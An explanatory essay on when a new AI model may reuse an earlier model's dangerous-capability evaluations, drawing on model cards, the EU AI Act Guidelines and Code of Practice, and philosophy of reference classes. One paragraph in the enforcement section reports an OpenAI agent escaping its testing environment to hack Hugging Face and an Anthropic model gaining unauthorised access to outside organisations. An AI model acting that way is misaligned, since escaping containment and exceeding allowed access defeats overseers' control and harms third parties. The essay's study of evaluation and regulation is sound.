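# When a new AI model inherits its predecessor's safety evaluations: model families and substantial modification as reference class choices

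## What it means for a model to inherit a safety evaluation

Before releasing their most capable AI models, developers test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Thorough testing takes specialists and time, and new models now come out within weeks of each other, so developers often test one model in full and use the results as evidence about later models that resemble it. A model *inherits* a safety evaluation when its developer or a regulator accepts an earlier model's results in place of fresh tests. Company policies, European Union law and official EU guidance contain rules on when this may happen. Most of these rules group models, for example by shared training run or similar test scores.

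For example, when Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026, it did not rerun its full set of tests for the most severe risks. It also did not rely on results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it had built 3.6 Flash from. Instead, the model card (the document that accompanies a release), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), cited tests of a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February. According to the card, 3.1 Pro was Google's most generally capable model and had not reached any "critical capability level", Google's term for a level of ability at which a model could pose severe risk without extra safeguards. Google reasoned that 3.6 Flash was unlikely to reach one either, because it showed no material gain over 3.1 Pro in the areas that matter for those levels. Google did run new tests for cyberattacks, because earlier models in the series had already reached the alert threshold,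 an early-warning mark below the critical level. It found that 3.6 Flash was still short of the critical level.

This argument depends entirely on the comparison between the two models, but the card gives no figures for the assessments behind it. The card does give ordinary benchmark scores, and some rose a lot. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, the scores were 49% and 12%. Machine learning research is one of the areas in which Google defines critical levels. The higher MLE-Bench score is therefore a reason to want the missing figures, though it does not refute Google's conclusion, because Google reported a different test for that area when it assessed 3.1 Pro.

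Google could instead have grouped the model with the descendants of 3.5 Flash, with the whole Gemini 3 series, or with models no stronger than 3.1 Pro. Each of these groups is a *reference class*, a set of cases used to draw a conclusion about another case, and the choice of class can change that conclusion.

One month later Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, built from 3.6 Flash, and this time it ran new tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that some of the experts who probed the model got accurate, usable information for every step of both weapons scenarios they tried. Google judged that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though not the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had stayed below that alert threshold in February. If Google had let 3.7 Flash inherit the February results too, it would have missed the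 warning. However, Google had moved to a newer version of its safety policy in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. The two model cards also don't show whether 3.6 Flash would already have reached the alert threshold.

### Training, versions and tests

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, which determine what text it produces for a given input. In *pre-training*, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. *Post-training* is everything the developer does to the weights afterwards, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests, reason at length and use software tools. *Fine-tuning* is further training of existing weights on a narrower set of examples.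 It is part of post-training, but outsiders with access to the weights can do it too.

Models that descend from one another through shared weights form a *lineage*. Models can also be related through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The student can come to behave much like its teacher without sharing any of its weights.

Regulators measure the size of a training effort in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For a standard model the usual estimate is

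training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of text units in the training data).

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion units of text would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the most important compute threshold in EU law. This estimate doesn't account for how well the developer used that computation, so two models with equal compute can differ a good deal in ability.

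A developer can release one set of weights in several forms, or *model versions*, each with its own fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The results of testing what the underlying weights can do should apply to both versions, but a test of how well Fable blocks harmful requests has little bearing on Mythos.

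A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI updated two models in October 2026 without renaming them and published new evaluations in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Later that month it released a model with a new name, GPT-6.1 Terra, but reported its safety results in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a supplement to a different model's documentation. Product names are therefore a poor guide to which models belong together.

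The tests at issue are mostly *dangerous capability evaluations*, which measure whether a model could do serious harm if it, or someone using it, tried to. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the source of the results that 3.6 Flash inherited, illustrates their range. In one task, the model cut the running time of a program for fine-tuning language models from 300 seconds to 47, while a human expert's solution took 94. Its average across the full set of such tasks was still below the alert threshold. In another study, Google compared the model's success at changing people's beliefs with that of material not produced by AI.

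Safety evaluation results describe a model in a particular set-up, including its tools and how long it has to think, and changing the set-up can change the results. In 2025 OpenAI offered a "pro" setting of GPT-5, which ran the same model with more computation in parallel for each answer. OpenAI treated its existing results as a close enough stand-in and did not repeat the tests. Google DeepMind did test a comparable setting of Gemini 3.1 Pro, called Deep Think, on cyberattack tasks. After accounting for the cost of the extra computation, it found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. OpenAI's assumption may well have been right for GPT-5, but Google DeepMind's result suggests that guesses about even a small change of set-up, such as that more thinking makes a model more dangerous, can be wrong.

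### Identity, reassessment and evidence

When a developer changes a model, three questions come up, and the rules often run them together.

- **Identity:** is this, in law, still the same model?
- **Duty to reassess:** must the developer assess its risks again?
- **Evidential use:** may the old results serve as evidence about it?

Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly in January and releases it. In March, it gives the model a web browser and permission to run code, without changing the weights. This is still the same model on almost any definition, but the company has good reason to assess it again because it can now do things on the internet that it couldn't do in a chat window. The January results on chemistry knowledge still hold, but the results on breaking into networks came from a model without these tools, so they are no longer reliable.

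In June the company trains a second, much smaller model from scratch on the same data, and it scores below the January model on every benchmark. This is plainly a different model. If it is below the law's compute threshold, the company may have no legal duty to assess it for large-scale risks. The January results are still fairly good evidence about the small model, at least as a ceiling on what it can do. They are poor evidence of how reliably it refuses harmful requests, because the company had to train that behaviour into it separately.

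So the March release is the same model but needs new tests, while the June release is a new model, but the old tests are still informative about it. A rule that requires no new assessment for the same model would wrongly exempt the March release. Even when the law requires no new assessment, the old results may not hold. A legislature can decide what counts as one model and when a developer must test, but it cannot decide whether January's results are informative about June's model, because that depends on the two models.

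The ceiling argument is common. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had built 3 Flash from, because 3 Flash was less capable and 3 Pro had reached no critical level. Google could no longer call the new model weaker overall when it released 3.6 Flash, so it had to make the narrower and more delicate claim that the gains lay outside the dangerous areas.

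Developers also mix old and new evidence within a single release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports new tests on biology, cyberattacks and AI research. For biology, Anthropic also argued that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had held the earlier model below Anthropic's higher risk level. For the risk that the model might act against its developer's intentions, Anthropic kept the overall judgement from the previous month's risk report. A model can therefore inherit its evaluation for some risks but not others.

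### Who makes the rules

The main law is the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, which apply to AI *systems*, meaning products such as a tool for sorting job applications. Separate rules cover general-purpose *models*, on which other companies build such products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

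The Act provides little detail on when a changed model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, address that question. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission also enforces the rules on models and relies on its own reading when it does so. A provider that departs from the Guidelines should therefore expect to have to defend its view.

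The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary. Providers that don't sign it can show by other suitable means that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to assess such a model before release and to send a report on it to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission. They also promise to repeat the assessment in certain cases, such as when the way AI systems use the model changes substantially. That promise would probably cover the March release in the example above, even though its weights had not changed.

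Leading developers also write their own policies, usually called *frontier safety frameworks*, which they apply to their own models and can amend. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google aims to identify the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk, detect when a model reaches them, and prepare countermeasures. Signatories of the Code must have a framework, so a developer's own choices about when to test also affect how it complies with EU law.

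The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If an updated version of such a model counts as the same model, its provider can claim the later deadline.

### Where EU enforcement stands

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,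 2 December 2026). More than thirty providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These incidents gave some urgency to the EU AI Office's requests for information from both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the Office wrote to the companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Lawyers disagree on whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

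On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission declined to comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. A recall order would have to specify the version, as would any finding that a provider had tested the wrong one. The AI Office also has limited capacity to run its own tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit will probably have to judge most models from documents their providers submit, and for an updated model those documents may consist largely of an earlier model's results.

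## The reference class problem and how to judge a grouping of models

Before the AI Office can rely on an earlier model's results, it has to choose a reference class for the new model. Philosophers of probability have argued about how to choose one since the nineteenth century. Lawyers took up the question because courts face the same choice whenever someone offers statistics about a group as evidence about one person.

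### From Venn to Hájek

John Venn, a logician, first stated the reference class problem in 1866, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. An event belongs to many classes, and the outcome we want to predict may be common in some and rare in others. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) repeats an example in which Jones is a Texan and a philosopher, 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Both statistics are sound, but they lead to confident and opposite predictions about whether Jones is a millionaire. The same problem could arise for a new AI model if every earlier model in its lineage passed a safety test but most models with the same benchmark scores failed it.

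Hans Reichenbach, who held that a probability is the frequency of an outcome in an endless series of cases, advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, explains that this advice doesn't settle which class to use, because a narrower class contains fewer cases and so its statistics are less reliable. Reichenbach knew this, and thought that a single event has no probability in the strict sense and that practical considerations often decide which class to use.

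Salmon's own answer was to narrow a class only in ways that make a difference. To estimate whether a man called John Smith will be alive in ten years, we consider his age, health and occupation, and ignore his eye colour. Moving from 42-year-old American men to 42-year-old American steeplejacks changes the survival rate we expect. Moving on to steeplejacks with even-numbered licence plates only throws away data. In symbols, a property F is *statistically relevant* to an outcome O within a class C if

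P(O | C and F) ≠ P(O | C).

A class is *homogeneous* for O if no property divides it in a way relevant to O, leaving aside properties we could apply only by already knowing which members have O. Salmon recommended using the broadest homogeneous class that includes the case.

By this definition, a class is homogeneous only for a particular outcome, such as knowledge of chemistry or refusal of harmful requests. Salmon's rule also doesn't always give a single answer. In his example, a draw from an urn belongs to two equally broad homogeneous classes. Red comes up a quarter of the time in one class and three quarters of the time in the other, and there is no basis for choosing between them.

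We rarely know that a class is homogeneous, so Salmon allowed two substitutes. A class is *epistemically* homogeneous if we suspect that its members differ but don't know what separates them. His example was infections that do or don't respond to penicillin, for reasons nobody had yet found. A class is *practically* homogeneous if we know what separates the members but sorting them would be too much trouble. He considered it a serious error to use a mixed class when neither excuse applies. A developer that skips a test usually has only the practical excuse, since it could run the test to find out whether the new model differs. That excuse is reasonable for a study that takes outside experts months, but weak for an automated test that runs overnight.

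Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that can guide decisions, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies. Salmon had thought that degree-of-belief theories had no special difficulty with single cases. If such a theory requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, a developer can be 99.9% sure that its model is safe and a critic 50% sure, and neither has a reason under the theory to change their mind. If the theory also requires beliefs to fit the evidence, someone has to decide which evidence to use, and that again involves choosing a reference class.

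Hájek responded to the problem by treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On his view, "the probability that B passes" is incomplete until we add a condition, such as that B belongs to class C. He conceded that we still have to decide which condition to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on his argument and concludes that the real problem is working out which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs. So a developer that calls its model "unlikely" to reach a critical level has relied on a reference class, even if it gives no frequency.

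### How courts choose a class

The best-known legal example is the sentencing of Charles Shonubi. Officers at New York's JFK airport arrested him in December 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. He had made seven earlier trips without being caught, and the court needed to estimate how much he had smuggled in total. The prosecution's expert had data on 117 Nigerian smugglers arrested at the airport over about fifteen months. He simulated 100,000 sets of seven trips by drawing amounts from these cases, and concluded that there was a 99% probability that Shonubi had carried a total of at least 2,090.2 grams on his earlier trips.

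Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colyvan, Regan and Ferson asked in 2001 why the court should draw conclusions from smugglers and not from toll collectors. Smugglers are obviously the better class, but it is harder to state a principle that explains why and would also settle closer disputes. Cheng (2009) points out in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that the parties to a case won't propose silly classes. A woman who blames a chemical spill for her cancer will compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of the disease, and the company will compare her with smokers.

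Cheng proposed to treat the choice as a problem of *model selection*, which here means deciding how complicated a curve to fit to some data. A straight line may miss a real bend. A curve that wriggles through every point also fits the random noise, so it predicts new points badly. Broad classes have the first fault and narrow classes the second. Statisticians have formulas for balancing the two, such as Akaike's information criterion:

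AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of quantities fitted to the data and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better, so an extra distinction has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the increase in k. Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the best possible class, but he argues that courts don't need it because they only have to decide which side's class is better.

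Franklin thinks a simpler method is to find the features that correlate with the outcome and take the cases that share all of them. For Shonubi, that means Nigerian smugglers at JFK in that period. If there are too few such cases, we have to combine figures from broader classes, and Franklin says nobody has solved the problem of how to do that. It hardly matters which broader class we use when they all give similar estimates, but when they conflict, as they do for Jones, any combination is unreliable.

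Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, are more sceptical. They argue that nothing in nature favours one class over another, so a number that depends on the class is an arbitrary measure of the strength of the evidence. Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, accepts that the problem is everywhere but denies that it makes formal analysis useless. Someone has to use judgement to pick a class, but the calculation can still help after that. I don't think abandoning statistics would help either side, since other kinds of evidence have the same problem.

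A witness can be nervous and also give a detailed description, and nervous people may differ in reliability from people who give detailed descriptions. Fresh tests of an AI model have the same problem, because the assessor still has to infer how the model will behave in public use from how it behaved in the test. They are better evidence than its predecessor's tests because they remove the uncertain step of inferring from one model to another.

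Expert witnesses often deal with the problem by reporting figures for several classes. In *Darling v. State*, a Florida murder case, the DNA expert gave separate figures for African-Americans, Caucasians and Southeastern Hispanics, since the killer could have belonged to any of these groups. Always using only the class that most favours the accused may throw away strong evidence, for example if a DNA profile matches one person in 10 in one group and one in 100 million in another. A regulator that always used the most alarming class would likewise reject almost every inherited result.

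Sometimes the choice of reference class doesn't change the decision. Statisticians who later reanalysed the Shonubi data found that the evidence for a total above 3,000 grams was unstable because it depended on a few extreme values. Even on the reading most favourable to Shonubi, the total was above the 1,000-gram threshold. An assessor of AI models can run the same check by trying several plausible classes and seeing whether any of them puts the new model over the relevant threshold.

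Cheng's method is harder to apply to AI models. It needs plenty of data and two competing proposals, but often only the developer proposes a class for its model.

### The inheritance argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind an inherited evaluation has this form:

1. Model A passed the test.
2. A and B belong to class C.
3. Members of C differ little in the tested property.
4. So B would pass.

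The first premise omits the margin by which A passed. If the alarm line is 30, scores of 12 and 29 both pass, but a 29 is much weaker evidence that a successor would pass too. The score also depends on the testers' skill. If they failed to draw out what A could do, a developer that reuses the result for B repeats their mistake.

For any two models, some choice of C makes the second premise true, so that premise supports little by itself. The choice of C can also make the argument circular. If C is "models no more dangerous than A", the conclusion follows easily, but the developer can't place B in C without already knowing how dangerous B is. Salmon's *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes* (1977) rules out such classifications by requiring the classifying property to be logically independent of the outcome.

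He also ruled out classifications that depend on later events. If a town newspaper reports each fatal accident the day after it happens, we could sort days by whether the previous day's paper came out two days before an issue reporting an accident. This would separate the days with accidents from the rest almost perfectly, but nobody could do the sorting until the accidents had happened. The class "models that cause no serious incident in their first year" has the same fault, because nobody can tell on the day of release which models belong to it. A shared pre-training run avoids both faults, because the developer knows about it before release and it doesn't presuppose the test result, though it could still be a poor guide to that result.

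The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which researchers can check by measuring related models. "Little" has to mean little compared with the gap between A's score and the alarm line. A spread of five points is harmless if A is forty points below the line, but serious if A is only three points below it.

Even if all three premises are true, B may not be a typical member of the class. A second expert in the Shonubi case raised this objection, suggesting that smugglers carry more as they gain experience, so data from arrests might overstate what a beginner carried. The judge replied that beginners practise by swallowing grapes, so they would learn quickly. The data didn't record how many trips each smuggler had made, so nobody could measure the effect. There is more reason to expect a trend with AI models, because developers usually build a successor to be more capable than its predecessor.

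### When a retest is worth its cost

Suppose A scored 20 on a test of some dangerous ability, and the alarm line is 30. Nobody has tested B. Assume that B's score equals A's score plus a random change, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chance that B has reached the line is

P(B ≥ 30) = 1 − Φ((30 − 20) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. If σ is 4, the line is 2.5 standard deviations away and the chance is about 0.6%. If σ is 10, the line is only one standard deviation away and the chance is about 16%.

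Whether these chances justify a retest depends on how bad each error is. Suppose missing a crossing is 50 times as bad as running a retest, and a retest would always catch the crossing and prevent the loss. Retesting is then worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is above 1/50, or 2%. That chance reaches 2% at a σ of about 4.9, so the developer can let B inherit the result if σ is 4, but should retest if σ is 10.

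Now suppose that successors score 5 points higher on average, so that the expected score for B is 25.

| Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance that B reaches 30 | Expected cost of skipping, in retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 16% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 11% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 31% | 15.4 |

With the trend, retesting is worthwhile even when σ is 4. An average gain of 1.8 points is enough to raise the chance of crossing the threshold to 2%. Close resemblance within a family is therefore not enough to justify inheriting a predecessor's evaluations, since the models can improve in small, regular steps until one crosses the threshold.

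Other small changes have the same effect. If A's score of 20 has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 3, the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the chance rises to 2.3%. If B's successor also inherits A's result, two independent changes separate that successor from A. The standard deviation is then 4 × √2, or about 5.7, and the chance is 3.9%, so in this example the developer can safely skip one retest but not two in a row.

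The cost ratio matters just as much, and the figure of 50 is invented. Retesting is worthwhile in every row of the table if a missed crossing costs 1,000 times as much as a retest, but only in the last row if it costs 5 times as much. The normal distribution is also an assumption, and it would understate the risk if abilities sometimes increase suddenly.

The developer also has to know σ, which brings back Reichenbach's trade-off. Suppose it has tested four earlier pairs of predecessor and successor in a narrow class, and the changes within pairs have a standard deviation of 4. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 2.3 to 15. This includes the break-even value of 4.9, so the developer can't tell from these data whether to retest. With thirty pairs the interval is 3.2 to 5.4, which still includes 4.9. The developer would need about sixty pairs to exclude it.

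Records that show only passes and failures are even less informative. If five models out of five passed, the failure rate in their class could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 2% would take 149 passes in a row.

A developer can get more data by broadening the class, for example to include older models or larger changes, but this may hide the updates most likely to cross the threshold. Suppose 95% of the updates in a broad class are minor, with a σ of 4, and 5% are major, with a σ of 10. There is no trend, and every predecessor scored 20. The average chance of crossing is then about 1.4%, which is below the 2% limit, so a rule based on the average would let every update inherit its predecessor's evaluations. Yet each major update has a 16% chance of crossing. Salmon would advise separating major updates from minor ones, because the size of an update is relevant,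 but not dividing them further by an irrelevant factor such as the month of release.

### Five questions for any rule

The legal scholar Christian Dahlman has suggested questions for courts to ask about a proposed reference class, including whether it is homogeneous and whether it treats the people in it unfairly. For rules that group AI models, these five are the most useful:

1. **What is the class?** The rule should make clear which models belong together, and what they share should have some bearing on the risk.
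2. **For which property?** A class that supports conclusions about what models know may support none about how they behave or how well their safeguards work.
3. **How much do members vary?** The spread matters relative to the distance from the alarm line, and so does any tendency for successors to score higher.
4. **Who assigns membership, and on what evidence?** Outsiders can check some criteria against records. Others depend on the judgement of the developer, which saves the cost of a retest if it decides that the model belongs.
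5. **Which error costs more?** An unnecessary retest costs the developer time and money, while the harm from a missed crossing may fall mostly on other people. A rule that is reasonable for a mild risk may therefore be too lax for a severe one, even if the models vary by the same amount.

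## The EU rule for the original provider: one pre-training run is one model

When a company updates its own model, the EU counts the result as a new model only if the company has run pre-training again. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's lifecycle from the start of its "large pre-training run", the main run that builds general abilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is the same model, even if someone else develops it on the provider's behalf.

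A provider can therefore retrain a model heavily and rename it, and the Commission will still treat it as the same model. For example, Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash are one model under the Guidelines if they all come from the same pre-training run.

The Commission chose this broad definition because providers develop models in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The Guidelines give three examples: distillation, *quantisation* (storing each weight less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run) and *merging* (combining the weights of several models). In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that providers often make small changes after release, and sometimes do much heavier post-training and market the result under a new name. It found no good way to separate the changes that matter from the rest. "For now", it treats every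 version that one provider derives from one pre-training run as the same model, to give companies legal certainty.

The European Commission approved the text of the Guidelines on 18 July 2025, and its page for them gives only that date and lists no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for them but describes no new content, so those dates are probably mistakes.

The broad definition also affects who can claim the August 2027 deadline for older models. The Commission accepts that a current release may qualify for the extra time if it descends from an old enough pre-training run. It also says that outsiders may need non-public details of the training to tell whether a release is a new model. A provider could therefore delay its duties by continuing to build on an old run, and the public might be unable to check whether it was entitled to the delay.

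### The compute threshold that the Commission dropped

The Commission's first proposal, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* from April 2025, also treated a second large pre-training run as the start of a distinct model. Unlike the final rule, it proposed that a provider's own modifications could create a distinct model if they used enough compute. It cited a recital of the Act, which says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models".

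The proposal had two thresholds, each a third of the compute at which a set of duties begins:

- **About 3 × 10^21 FLOP** for the duties on all general-purpose models. The AI Office then planned to presume that a model was general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, a figure the Commission later raised to 10^23.
- **About 3 × 10^24 FLOP** for the duties on models with systemic risk. Here the modification also had to change the systemic risk significantly, but the AI Office would presume that it did above this amount.

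A modification below the threshold would produce a new version of the same model. A distinct model would have needed its own documentation and risk assessment, while a new version only "may warrant" a new assessment. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* gave the example of a provider that fine-tunes its own pre-trained model above the threshold and must then draw up separate technical documentation.

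The lower threshold would have been easy to cross. For a model with 100 billion weights, 3 × 10^21 FLOP is enough to train on about 5 billion units of text. If the provider had pre-trained the model on 15 trillion units, that is about 0.03% of the original training, so a large developer could have created a "distinct model" with fairly ordinary fine-tuning. The higher threshold would have required training the same model on about 5 trillion units, or a third of the original training.

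By July, the two thresholds no longer applied to a provider's changes to its own models. The focus on the large pre-training run remained, although the AI Office had warned in April that it was "especially likely to change".

The Commission's published explanation doesn't mention the April proposal, so we can only infer why it dropped the thresholds. The most likely reason is the one it gives for the final rule, that nobody knows where to draw the line. In work for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, outside experts similarly concluded that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*).

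This can't be the whole explanation, because the Commission kept a one-third compute threshold for outsiders who modify someone else's model. Without some threshold, outsiders couldn't tell when they had taken on a provider's duties. The original provider has those duties regardless, so the Commission loses little by dropping the threshold for original providers, as long as something else makes them reassess a model after a large change.

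### Why the same model can still need a full assessment

Under the Guidelines, providers must assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. This may include more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Code contains the detailed rules, which apply only to companies that sign it.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has a glossary that defines "model" differently depending on the context. Under the Code, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. When the Code compares one model with another, the word means a single version.

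If all versions from one pre-training run count as one model, a provider can't assess only its best-protected version and ignore a less restricted one with the same weights. Anthropic could otherwise do this with Fable and Mythos. Comparisons use the narrower meaning of "model", a particular version, so a provider can't pick whichever version of each model looks best on a given test.

Measure 1.2 of the Code sets up two levels of testing. At the lower level, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their frameworks. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, compute per answer, or the tools the model has. Depending on the results, they may have to test more broadly or do a full assessment.

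A full assessment has four steps: identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and start again. Signatories must complete one before first releasing a model and again when certain conditions in Measure 7.6 apply. They don't have to repeat parts of the model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate".

The lighter tests screen for problems, so their value depends on how many they catch. In one of the earlier examples, an untested successor had a 16% chance of reaching the alarm line, and a full retest was worthwhile if that chance exceeded 2%. Suppose a lighter test catches 80% of successors that reach the line and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the successor reaches the line is still about 3.7%, so the provider should run the full test. The lighter test would have to catch about 89%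 of such successors before a clean result made the full test unnecessary, but the Code sets no minimum detection rate for these tests.

Measure 7.6 serves the purpose that the April thresholds would have served. Signatories must update their report to the AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risks is "materially undermined". One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (what its set-up lets it do). Such a change may come from more post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. If the provider makes the change deliberately and plans to release the changed model, it must complete both the report update and a full assessment before release.

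This trigger works better than compute for the March release in the first section, where a company gave its model a web browser and permission to run code. That change used no training compute, so neither April threshold would have applied. Under Measure 7.6 the company would probably have to complete a full assessment before release, though it could reuse the January results on chemistry knowledge.

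Results can also become outdated when the model hasn't changed. Measure 7.6 lists better test methods as a possible reason to update the report, since they may show that the earlier assessment was wrong. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

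The phrase "still appropriate" is the weak point, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment but sets no limit on how much a version may change before an old result stops counting. The provider judges this first, and the AI Office sees the reasoning in the report. Small updates are a particular problem because each one may look immaterial compared with the previous release. The test in Measure 7.6 is whether the existing case for accepting the risks still holds, so it makes sense to compare each update with the last version that the provider assessed in full.

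Whether two versions legally count as the same model affects inheritance in one way. Measure 1.2 excuses signatories from repeating parts of "the model's previous" assessments. Under the Code, signatories should interpret its text in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act, so a broader definition of a model in the Guidelines lets a provider try to reuse more old assessments under this measure. A recital of the Code states the same principle more loosely, without limiting it to assessments of the same model, so a provider might argue for reusing assessments of other models too.

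### Four hard cases

Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it. The provider then uses another 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train it to reason through long problems. Nearly half of the total training compute comes after pre-training, but the reasoning version still counts as the same model under the EU rule.

Under the Guidelines, later training counts towards the same total, which is now 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and above the threshold for systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will cross the threshold. It may have no earlier systemic risk assessment to inherit, because the first release was below the threshold and did not require one.

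If the first release had already been above the threshold, the reasoning version would not cross it again, and the outcome would depend on Measure 7.6. Under the April proposal, the AI Office would have presumed that so much training created a distinct model with its own assessment. Now the provider has to recognise that the change is material. It could hardly deny that here, but it could still argue about which old results to keep. Results on what the model knows may remain reasonably valid, but results on long tasks, such as planning and carrying out a cyberattack, come from a version that lacked the ability the provider has just added.

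A provider can distill a large model into a small one by training the small one on text the large one wrote. The small model shares no weights with the large one, and if it learns its general abilities from a very large amount of text, its training looks like a large pre-training run of its own. That suggests it is a separate model, although the Guidelines name distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundary between models.

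The Commission's rule for counting compute fits the second reading better. A provider must count the computation it used to generate the student's training text, unless that text is publicly accessible. It does not have to count the computation it used to train the teacher. For example, a teacher with 200 billion weights might learn from 20 trillion units of text, and a student with 10 billion weights might learn from 2 trillion units that the teacher wrote. Per weight and per unit of text, generation takes about 2 operations and training takes about 6.

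| Activity | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Generating the student's training text | 8 × 10^23 |
| Training the student on it | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Total that counts for the student | 9.2 × 10^23 |

If the student counts as a separate model, it is at less than a tenth of the systemic risk threshold, and its provider does not have to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designates the student. All the teacher's duties apply if the student counts as a version of the teacher. In both cases, the teacher's results are useful mainly as an upper limit on the student's abilities, like the January results for the June model in the first section.

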